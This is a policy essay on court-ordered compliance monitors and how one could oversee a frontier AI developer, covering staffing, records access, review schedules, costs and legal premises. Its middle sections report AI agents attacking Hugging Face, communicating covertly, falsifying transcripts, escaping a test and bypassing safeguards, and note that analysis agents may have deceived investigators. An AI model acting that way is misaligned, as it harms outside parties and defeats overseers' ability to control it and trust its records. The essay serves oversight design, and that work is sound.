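| High-risk | 16 of 80 (20%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Low-risk | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All companies | 17 of 100 (17%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

The monitors prevented 17 crimes, yet the companies that had them reoffended slightly more often than companies without monitors. A researcher could find the benefit by comparing companies with the same level of risk. But prosecutors assess risk using confidential evidence, so a researcher who sees only the published settlement may not be able to tell which companies were high-risk.

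Differences in detection make the comparison more misleading. Suppose the government learns of every new crime at companies with monitors, but only half of those at other companies. The official figures would then show that 17 percent of monitored companies reoffended, compared with 8 percent of the others, so monitors would appear to double the reoffending rate even though they had halved it.

Other errors can make monitors look better than they are. A company usually gets a monitor after an especially bad period, so its record would probably improve somewhat anyway. Employees may also behave well until the monitor leaves. A company can also count as monitored before its monitor arrives. The Department took 15 months to choose a monitor in one case GAO studied, and more than 17 months in two others.

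The threat of a monitor may also improve companies that never get one. The Anti-Corruption Report's *Assessing the Criminal Division's 2025 Take on Compliance Monitors* calls a monitor "one of the most dreaded outcomes" for a company under investigation. If a company fixes its compliance program to avoid a monitor, a simple comparison of companies with and without monitors would make its good record look like evidence that monitors are unnecessary, even though the threat of one led to the improvement.

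Even a perfectly fair comparison would need an impractical number of companies to show whether monitors prevent rare disasters. Suppose a company has a 2 percent chance of a catastrophic accident each year, and a monitor cuts this to 1 percent. Over a three-year monitorship, the chance of having no accident rises from about 94 to 97 percent, so a clean record is almost no evidence that the monitor worked. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, a study would need nearly 800 companies with monitors and as many without, but GAO found only 48 monitorships in about 16 years.

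The most convincing test would be to assign monitors by lottery when prosecutors are unsure whether a company needs one. Companies assigned a monitor would object to paying millions of dollars because of chance, and a judge might agree with them. Researchers could instead compare similar companies that settled shortly before and after Galeotti changed the monitor policy in May 2025, since the date of a settlement may have little to do with how risky the company is. But Compliance Week describes the new policy as part of a generally lighter approach to enforcement. If prosecutors also investigate less, they will find fewer repeat offenses, and companies without monitors will look better than they are.

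### What each side can fairly claim

Supporters of monitors can point to Goh's result and to specific changes in companies' behavior, such as PG&E's shift of tree work to its riskiest power lines. Their case is strongest where failures are very expensive. A $25 million monitor pays for itself by cutting the chance of a $10 billion disaster by a quarter of a percentage point. No study could detect such a small effect, so supporters have to argue from how monitoring works rather than from measured results. That argument can be reasonable, but it could also justify almost any expense.

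Skeptics can reply that the government has required monitors for decades with little evidence that they reduce crime. Carnival kept breaking the law under court supervision, and MoneyGram needed far longer than planned to satisfy the government. Galeotti complains that monitors can "stray from their core mission", and some of what companies told GAO fits that complaint. Monitors also tend to recommend policies, training and assessments, which a company can adopt on paper while little changes in its nursing homes or factories. But saying that monitorships are only for show goes too far, because the nursing home companies acted on most of their monitors' advice, and the lack of good outcome data doesn't show that the advice failed.

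A monitor needs an authority willing to act. Two of the nursing home companies cooperated only after the inspector general used penalties, and Carnival's executives had to answer to a judge. Monitoring costs little compared with the worst failures, but it can be a serious burden for a small company. Supporters and critics disagree mostly about how often a monitor finds something that the company would not have found or fixed on its own. Monitors could keep a list of each serious problem they find, whether the company already knew about it, and how long the company took to fix it. This would show what companies get for their money, though it would not prove that monitors prevent disasters.

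## Expertise, access and review schedule for a monitor at a frontier AI developer

To find serious problems that a frontier AI developer had missed, a monitor would need engineers, access to internal records, and a review schedule that kept up with new models. Outsiders invited by OpenAI and Anthropic have already done parts of this job. The best-documented example is a short investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

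### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed to the investigation on July 29, 16 days after the attack ended. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at the company over three visits. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out four weeks after the agreement. OpenAI gave them the messages its agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. The investigators took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

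Three people could not read all this in six days, since a single transcript often ran to the equivalent of millions of words. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The agents wrote over a thousand pages of analysis, but one missed a large amount of data and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took a while to catch some of the errors, and could not rule out that the agents had deceived them. A monitor could reduce the risk of deception by using a model from a different source, perhaps a downloadable one that could run inside the developer's offices without sending the developer's records to a competitor.

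For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a much larger set. The investigators tested it by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages.

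OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how training had produced the behavior, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the planned fixes would help. The investigators could not run the model most responsible for the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, though the investigators could say whether an important redaction had gone unexplained.

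Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but admit that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in again affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. A monitor with court-ordered access would have less reason to worry about this.

### The team

The table suggests a team for a large developer. The numbers are illustrative.

| Role | Staff | What they would check |
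|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | 5 | Whether the developer's safety tests measure what they are supposed to, and how its models do on the monitor's own tests |
| Security | 3 | Whether test environments are isolated, and who can use unreleased models |
| Training infrastructure | 3 | Whether the list of training runs is complete and the logs cover every agent |
| Incident investigation | 3 | What happened, who knew, and whether staff missed similar cases |
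| Audit | 2 | Whether samples are fair, records agree with one another, and the developer has carried out recommendations |
| Law | 2 | What the order requires, and whether claims of privilege or secrecy are valid |

A law firm could fill the last role and perhaps some of the audit and investigation roles. If a developer handed over 285 transcripts and a signed statement that these were the relevant ones, lawyers could question the person who signed it. But the lawyers would need engineers to trace random messages back to the agents that wrote them and to recognize when an AI system's summary of a transcript was wrong. Engineers working alone might accept a claim of privilege that a lawyer would have challenged.

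Small technical teams can find problems within weeks. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. Later that year, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's list of its work.

Some roles would be much harder to fill than others. Gomez and colleagues point out that checking a model's behavior requires AI safety specialists, who are scarce, while ordinary IT and security auditors can do much of the work on access controls and logging. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors fill gaps in their expertise by using subcontractors or forming consortia. The team would also need someone to protect its own files. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents, including the theft of a key for using public AI models,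 although it believes the attackers did not access anything sensitive.

### Records and access

The order appointing a monitor should list the main records the developer must provide, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate over each one.

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Incident logs, including alerts that staff dismissed | Whether the developer notices and reports losses of control |
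| Training-run approvals | Who let a run start, on what evidence and with what conditions |
| Evaluation results, including failed and abandoned tests | Whether the developer published only the favorable results |
| Exceptions to policy | Who waived a safety rule, why and for how long |
| Computing records | Whether any runs or agents are missing from the other records |

The exceptions may reveal the most, because each one records a decision to set aside a rule that staff knew about. Such a log should include decisions like the advice at OpenAI in June 2026 that staff did not have to stop the hacking tests.

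Developers have already shown outsiders some records of this kind. When METR reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026, it saw a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version. METR notes in its review that it also received answers to more than two dozen questions. Investigating an incident requires more access. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for earlier signs of the behavior.

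The software under investigation at an AI developer may have tampered with the logs, which is not usually a risk with a bank's records. Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, apparently as experiments. They found no sign that agents had managed to rewrite earlier records. A monitor should therefore receive a separate copy of the logs as the developer creates them, stored where neither the developer's agents nor its staff can change it.

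### Assurance levels and framework reviews

Even with good access, a monitor could not be certain it had seen everything. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular AI system. At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company. At level 3, the auditor takes still less for granted, and at level 4 the auditor could rule out any deception serious enough to matter. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

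Level 2 is therefore the most a court could reasonably demand, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. But a court can also penalize deception, for example by treating incomplete records as a violation of the order. This would not help a monitor detect a missing transcript, but it would give staff a strong reason not to leave one out.

A monitor would also have to check whether the developer follows its own safety framework. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* sets out six questions about how to arrange such a review and describes a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach to each. The answers below are one way a court order could settle these questions.

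| Question | Possible answer in an order |
|---|---|
| Who conducts the review? | The monitor's team, with outside specialists in fields such as biology |
| What information can they use? | All the records listed above, and interviews without managers present |
| How do they assess compliance? | They mark each promise as kept, broken or too vague to check |
| What do they publish? | A summary, with sensitive details in a sealed annex |
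| How do the findings affect decisions? | The developer must answer each "broken" finding in writing before it releases the model |
| When does the review happen? | Before each major release, and whenever the developer changes the framework |

The "too vague to check" category would stop a developer from getting a clean review by promising very little. But a developer could keep every promise and still use poor tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, distinguishes between confirming a developer's results and testing its safety claims by different methods. The monitor would need to do both, because rerunning a hacking test can confirm the score even if the test measures skill at puzzles rather than the ability to attack a real network.

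A monitor could leave some routine checks to the developer's internal auditors, who report to the board. Gomez and colleagues describe three ways to set up such a team: in-house, outsourced, or led by an internal chief auditor with outside specialists. The third would probably suit a monitored developer best, because the specialists could supply scarce skills and the chief auditor could continue the work after the monitor left. Internal auditors could check access rights and approvals every month, and the monitor could repeat a sample of their checks. But in December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that developers had independent assurance covering their whole organization. A monitor might therefore have to spend the first year helping to create an internal audit team.

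### What embedded evaluators can see

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to give outsiders longer access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already had a joint business group. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments.

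OpenAI named four assessors on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Task | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the access OpenAI agrees to |
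| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, acknowledges that these assessors are credible and that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's and that OpenAI will decide on any request for more. According to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. The founder of another safety group complained that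 no assessor can read OpenAI's internal chat. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will give its full findings to the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit. An internal model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). If Transluce found similar behavior in another internal model, the public might not hear about it.

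Employees may also be afraid to talk to a monitor. OpenAI dismissed three people in the fall of 2026 for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, but OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, the order appointing a monitor should let employees approach the monitor without telling their managers and forbid the developer to punish them for it.

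The order should also change which side has to make its case when the two disagree about access. In the pilots, an assessor has to persuade OpenAI to grant it. A court order could instead require the developer to provide what the monitor reasonably requests unless it persuades a judge otherwise.

### An ordinary monitorship in 2026

The usual deadlines for a monitor under a deferred prosecution agreement would suit this work poorly. In a hypothetical case, OpenAI signs such an agreement on January 1, 2026, prosecutors choose the monitor in 12 weeks, as Galeotti's policy intends, and the monitor uses all the time Stericycle's agreement allowed.

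| Date in 2026 | The monitorship | Events at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January 1 | OpenAI signs the agreement | |
| March 26 | The monitor starts work | |
| May 25 | The first review begins | During May, staff notice that supposedly separate agents are communicating |
| June 26 | The review is in its fifth week | METR publishes its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| July 11–13 | The review is in its seventh week | Agents attack Hugging Face |
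| September 22 | The first report is due | |

A developer that released a major model every 110 days would release two in the 264 days before the first report. If choosing the monitor took 207 days, as it did at Stericycle, the monitor would start on July 27, two weeks after the attack. The first report would then be due on January 23, 2027, by which time the developer would have released three models.

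*How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the dates of METR's evaluations, which suggest that 110 days is about right. METR's evaluations of OpenAI's models in April, August and November 2025 were 113 and 104 days apart. The only OpenAI model listed for 2026 is GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR doesn't evaluate every release, and the jump from version 5.1 suggests that OpenAI released other models in between.

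The monitor would have been free to raise concerns before September, and might have noticed the agents' messages and warned OpenAI. But an ordinary mandate does not include live access to logs, and a monitor in its seventh week might still have been interviewing managers.

Counting releases also understates the problem because a model can be dangerous before its release, as the Hugging Face attack showed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself.

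### A faster schedule

A better schedule would combine continuous access to logs with reviews triggered by important events. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar mixture for audits, including automated monitoring of things that change quickly and periodic reviews of those that change slowly, such as governance. The deadlines here are illustrative.

| Trigger | What the developer must do | What the monitor does |
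|---|---|---|
| A large training run | Give 14 days' notice | Checks the approval, planned tests and isolation before the run starts |
| Internal use of a new model | Give seven days' notice | Checks who can use it and whether the developer is monitoring it |
| A public release | Provide test results 14 days before | Checks compliance with the safety framework and repeats some tests |
| A loss of control | Report it within 72 hours | Sends investigators within two days if it is serious, and gives first findings in two weeks |
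| Restarting a test that broke the rules | Show that it has fixed the cause | Gives a written opinion within two days |
| The end of a quarter | Certify its list of incidents | Reports within 30 days on what it found and which earlier findings still hold |

Two weeks is fast for first findings, but the monitor would already have the logs and would not need to negotiate access. The Hugging Face investigators had to agree on terms first, and their report came out 44 days after the attack.

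The order would have to define a large training run. One simple definition would be any run that uses at least a tenth as much computing power as the developer's largest. A developer could avoid this threshold by splitting one run into several smaller ones, so the order should count related runs together. The threshold would also miss a small run that significantly changed a model's behavior, which is one reason for the monitor to check internal use and releases separately.

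The monitor could review governance every six months. METR has shown that a regular review of several companies is possible. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR ran a second exercise from August to October.

Publication of some findings in the quarterly report might have to wait until the developer has fixed the problems they describe. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix the problems its assessors find before they publish them. That is reasonable for a security flaw, but the order should set a limit, such as 30 days, and let only the judge extend it. The government should hear about the flaw immediately.

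### What it might cost

The figures below are assumptions, except the computing cost of each incident investigation, which comes from what METR and Redwood spent on the Hugging Face case.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 18 people at $600,000 each | $10.8 million |
| Offices, secure equipment and insurance | A quarter of the staff cost | $2.7 million |
| Computing for incident investigations | Six at $400,000 | $2.4 million |
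| Computing for the monitor's own tests | A fixed budget | $3.0 million |
| Total | | $18.9 million |

The monitorship would cost $56.7 million over three years, more than any in GAO's 2009 survey, though that survey covered few companies and prices have risen since. The average of $18.9 million a year would be less than 0.1 percent of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue. If good engineers cost twice as much, the yearly cost would rise to about $32 million. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on AI safety over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year.

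Eighteen people might not be enough. They would provide 216 person-months of work a year, and Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will take 24. The team could do nine projects of that size a year if it did nothing else, but several people would be busy with logs, releases and quarterly reports.

Finding the staff may be harder than paying for them. If courts imposed monitors on three developers at once, the monitors would need 15 model evaluators in total, and they would be competing for them with the developers and independent research groups. One such group, METR, has raised commitments of about $71 million over six months, so it can afford to compete. A court might have to let a monitor start with six or seven people and concentrate on incidents and large training runs while it hired the rest.

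## Whether a monitorship could meaningfully oversee AI safety

Even a skilled team with good access would achieve little if nobody enforced the order behind it. The case for imposing a monitor on a frontier AI developer depends on five premises:

1. The developer has committed a violation that justifies a monitor.
2. The monitor has a standard to check the developer against.
3. The developer believes that the government will act if it breaks the agreement.
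4. Overseeing one developer reduces the overall risk, even if its rivals carry on as before.
5. The monitor adds something to the oversight that already exists.

### A violation

Training a dangerous model is rarely a crime, and prosecutors may have no case over an AI agent's attack if no employee knew about it.

But a monitor can be imposed in several ways that do not require a crime. From January 2027, Illinois will ban material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk or about whether a developer follows its safety framework, according to National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. A state with such a law won't have to argue that general consumer law covers AI safety. From 2028, a large developer will also violate Illinois law if it fails to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, even if no one intended the incident.

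California's suit against OpenAI apparently relies on older laws. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that state Attorney General Bonta claims developers have "a moral and legal responsibility" to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks, even during testing. No court has accepted this claim yet.

The choice of claim affects what a monitor could do. California has brought both deception and nuisance claims. A deception claim leads most naturally to a monitor who checks whether the developer's public statements are true, much as the fraud charge against Boeing led to a proposal for a fraud monitor. A nuisance claim is about the tests themselves, so a state that wants someone to examine the tests should bring one, even if deception is easier to prove.

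This premise holds for a developer that has caused harm, missed a legal deadline or misled people, but not for one with a clean record.

### A standard

Developers write their own safety frameworks, and Illinois's annual review requirement won't stop a developer from promising very little. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, the industry group TechNet objected to the state's audit requirement because auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The federal government has a rulebook for frontier models but was keeping it private in August, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). Even if a monitor could read the rulebook, the public couldn't judge the monitor's findings against it.

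An order can avoid much of this problem by stating the duties itself. One of the promises that AI companies made to the White House from 2023 onward was to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. To score the companies, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, had to turn such promises into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits access to the weights to relevant staff. An order could be more precise still:

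> No more than 40 named employees may copy the weights of an unreleased model. The developer must log every copy. Each month, the monitor will compare the log with the list of names.

The monitor can find a violation of this rule without deciding whether the model is safe.

For testing, the order could attach the developer's framework as it stood on the day of signing. The developer could strengthen it freely but would need the judge's permission to weaken it. Otherwise, a developer that expected to break a promise could delete it first. But a fixed list of tests goes out of date. If every new model gets full marks on a hacking test, the test no longer shows which models are more dangerous. The order should therefore allow replacement tests that the monitor considers at least as demanding.

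Another objection is that prosecutors should not write safety rules at all. Arlen argues in *Prosecuting Beyond the Rule of Law* that prosecutors who create new duties through DPAs and NPAs face few limits and little judicial review. This is a good reason to distrust rules that prosecutors and a company negotiate in private. It is a much weaker objection to an order that a judge issues after hearing both sides, or to one whose duties come from published law, such as Illinois's 72-hour deadline.

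Private standards are developing too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new service from AICPA, an accountants' body, and the certifier AIUC. It combines an examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. Desai's firm sells AI assurance, so she has an interest in such standards being widely adopted.

### A believable threat

The federal government wants American AI developers to stay ahead. In October 2026, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to ensure "that America continues to lead the World", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). He has resisted calls to slow AI down, and in 2025 he signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. A developer could reasonably conclude that this government would never prosecute it, and treat a deferred prosecution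 agreement as a formality.

A smaller threat may be enough, though, if the developer expects the government to use it. The law professors Arlen and Kahan, in *Corporate Governance Regulation through Nonprosecution* (2017), set out the basic condition. A company has a financial reason to comply if the fine (*F*), multiplied by the probability that the government catches and punishes a breach (*P*), is at least as large as the cost of complying (*C*):

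*F* ≥ *C* ÷ *P*

Suppose that proper safety controls cost a developer $200 million a year. If the government catches only 5 percent of breaches, the fine has to be at least $4 billion to deter them. That is a fifth of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion, and officials might well refuse to impose it. If a monitor raises the detection rate to 80 percent, a fine of $250 million is enough. A good monitor therefore lets a government rely on a penalty it might actually impose.

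Existing penalties may still be too low. The bill Illinois legislators passed allows up to $3 million per violation, so a court would have to find at least 84 violations to reach $250 million. A settlement could set its own stipulated penalties, such as $5 million a day, at which a developer would owe $250 million after 50 days.

Some sanctions don't involve money. The government could refuse to give a developer new contracts while keeping the existing ones, which would disrupt agencies less than a complete ban. A court could also stop a single large training run until the developer fixed a particular fault, while the rest of the company kept working. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after an agent bypassed several safeguards, so a developer can evidently survive a pause.

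Some opponents of a general slowdown might accept this kind of sanction. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with a proposal for leading developers to slow down together, but said "we have to shut the labs down" if their experiments are unsafe, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

States do not have to share the president's priorities, and several are already suing OpenAI. But California could lose jobs and tax revenue if it treats its AI companies harshly, and Congress could restrict what states may do. On balance, the threat behind a federal DPA now looks weak, while a state court order with escalating penalties could be quite credible.

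### The effect of rivals

A monitor's fees would be a small expense for a large developer, but the developer could lose customers because of delays. Arlen and Kahan warn that imposing expensive duties on only some companies in an industry may distort competition and leave society worse off, particularly if every company should have the same duties. The danger in AI is that work moves from the monitored developer to a more careless one.

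If work moves from a monitored developer to an unmonitored rival, the effect on total risk depends on how careful the rival is. Suppose two developers each do half of the industry's risky work, and a monitor halves the risk of one developer's work. If they were equally careful beforehand, total risk falls by a quarter, and some of that benefit remains unless all of the monitored developer's work moves to the rival. But if the rival's work is twice as risky as the monitored developer's was before the monitor, the benefit disappears once a third of that developer's work has moved. The example leaves out the rival's response, which might be to hurry to exploit its advantage or to become more careful to avoid a monitor of its own.

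Authorities impose monitors on developers they have caught breaking the rules, although monitoring the most dangerous developer would make the most sense. A company that keeps good logs and reports its incidents is easier to catch.

The best reply is that one order can affect other companies. Once a set of log rules and repair deadlines has worked, a judge in a later case can adapt it much faster than the first judge could write it. The monitor can also tell regulators and legislators which duties reveal real problems and which only produce documents. An order issued in 2027 could provide some of this evidence before the Illinois audits start, but only if it allowed the monitor to share it.

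New York and California, like Illinois, have frontier AI laws. The three states account for about 40 percent of the US AI market, according to lawmakers' estimates cited by WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). If all three adopted a duty that had worked under the order, most large American developers would probably have to follow it, and the monitored company would be at less of a disadvantage. This would not help with developers in China, whom a US court could not easily reach.

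### What a monitor would add

Frontier developers will soon have several kinds of outside oversight without a monitor.

| Arrangement | What it provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois's law | A yearly outside audit of whether the developer follows its safety framework, from 2028 | The developer writes the framework, and much can change between audits |
| New York's law | One independent audit, when a developer becomes large enough for the law to cover it | Repeated checks |
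| California's law | Transparency and incident reporting | A required yearly audit |
| The EU's AI Act | Legal duties for general-purpose models, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026 | An outsider assigned full time to one company |
| The White House accord | An outside auditor that each company hires | Legal force and penalties |
| A court-ordered monitorship | Continuing access, and repairs that a judge can enforce | Developers that have not committed a violation |

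The accord is the weakest of these. Trump and executives from six companies signed the one-page document in September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to test them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it sets no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance, and doesn't identify the auditors. According to Desai, who worries about a firm auditing controls it helped design, the accord also doesn't define independence.

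In early December, the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An auditor could therefore start work a month before a company had decided on its minimum standards. The companies agreed only that they "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January.

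AI companies' record on their earlier promises to the White House gives some idea of what to expect. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on 30 questions about the commitments those companies had signed, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 52 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

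These scores reflect only what the companies made public, so they don't show that the companies broke about half of their promises. A company that protected its model weights well but published nothing about it would also have scored zero, and it might have had good security reasons for saying nothing. The White House had not set up any way to check, so outsiders could not tell whether a company had broken a promise or kept it without saying so. A monitor with access to the developer's records could check this.

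The Illinois law is a more serious challenge to the case for a monitor. Auditors will send their full reports to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency, and the attorney general can seek penalties. Once the audits begin, a monitor who only checked compliance with the framework would duplicate them. A monitor would add more by investigating a particular failure, confirming that it was fixed, and checking between audits that it hadn't happened again. The order could also cover duties the framework leaves out, such as the limit on copying weights.

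The European Commission can supervise a developer without waiting for a violation, which is a clear advantage over a monitorship. But it has a whole market to supervise, so it can't give one company's test environments the attention that a monitor could.

Assessing some risks takes expertise that a private monitor won't have. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* notes that the US government has classified intelligence and specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear defense that no private company can match. OpenAI was arguing for federal rules, which many companies prefer to different rules in every state, but the point is sound. A monitor checking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon should be able to ask government specialists for help.

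### When managers gain from weak controls

Even if existing oversight leaves a gap, a monitor may not be the right way to fill it. Arlen and Kahan argue that prosecutors should impose reforms such as a monitor on a company only when its senior managers or directors gain personally from weak controls that hurt the company. They call this problem "policing agency costs". Fines don't solve it, because the company pays them while the managers keep their bonuses.

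One example is a company expanding into a region with widespread corruption. Its chief financial officer and chief compliance officer will each earn a large bonus if revenue rises this year or next, and both are about to retire. Bribes would raise revenue now, and the fines would come after both had left. The two officers are best placed to provide the strict controls that would benefit shareholders, but they have a financial reason not to.

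An AI developer could have the same problem. Suppose its research and safety executives will receive large bonuses if a model comes out this quarter, and expect to sell their shares within a year. An agent escapes from a test, and they let the test continue because stopping it would delay the release. A monitor would help by giving information and oversight to someone who does not gain from the release. Certificates from named executives would help too, because the board would know whom to blame.

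Three other explanations for weak safety controls would not justify a monitor on this theory:

- **A mistake:** The managers want to control their agents but don't know how, or honestly misjudge what the rules require. Clearer rules or larger fines would be better.
- **A controlling owner:** A founder who controls the board and owns much of the company bears much of the cost of any fine, and can make managers improve the controls.
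- **A disaster too large for the company to pay for:** The shareholders themselves have too little reason to prevent it.

The last of these may be the most important for AI. Suppose a developer is worth $300 billion and has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is only $300 million. A safety measure that removed the risk for $1 billion a year would save society far more than it cost, but it would cost the shareholders more than it saved them, so a manager could reject it and still be serving them faithfully.

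For this problem, Arlen and Kahan recommend rules set in advance for every company that could cause such harm, with penalties for violations even when no accident follows. A monitor oversees only companies that the authorities have already caught. They argue that prosecutors should not fill the gap even if legislators have failed to act, because individual prosecutors usually know less about an industry than regulators do and tend to undervalue the costs of compliance.

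It is hard to disagree that general rules would be better. But this argument assumes that someone with more expertise can write them in time, and an AI developer could cause serious harm first. The argument also applies less to a state attorney general enforcing an AI law that the state's legislature passed, since the attorney general is not overriding anyone's decision.

The theory does suggest that, before appointing a monitor, a court should look for pay tied to release dates, messages in which executives overruled safety staff, or evidence that nobody told the board about an escape. Investigators are well placed to find these because they are already reading the company's records. If they find only honest confusion about how to control a new kind of software, the case for a monitor is weaker, although the public may be in just as much danger.

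### Conditions for all five premises

All five premises can be true together, but only under fairly specific conditions:

1. The violation concerns how the developer tests or runs its models, so that the monitor's job covers those activities.
2. The order lists duties that a monitor can check from records, and the developer can't weaken them on its own.
3. A judge can increase the penalties in steps, up to stopping a single training run, and the authority enforcing the order doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill.
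4. The developer's main rivals are not much more dangerous than it is, or will face similar duties before it loses much work to them.
5. The monitor can see or do things that the auditors required by law cannot, and the order shrinks as those auditors take over its routine checks.

If each of the five conditions independently had a 70 percent chance of being met, all five would be met only about 17 percent of the time. The chances are not really independent, because a determined attorney general with a good case could secure several of the conditions in one order.

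California's suit against OpenAI comes closest, because it concerns the tests themselves, a state is bringing it, and a judge could enforce the result. But California does not appear to have asked for a monitor, and a monitor would add the most before the Illinois audits begin in January 2028. A contested case filed in November 2026 could easily last past that date, so a settlement is more likely to produce a monitor in time.
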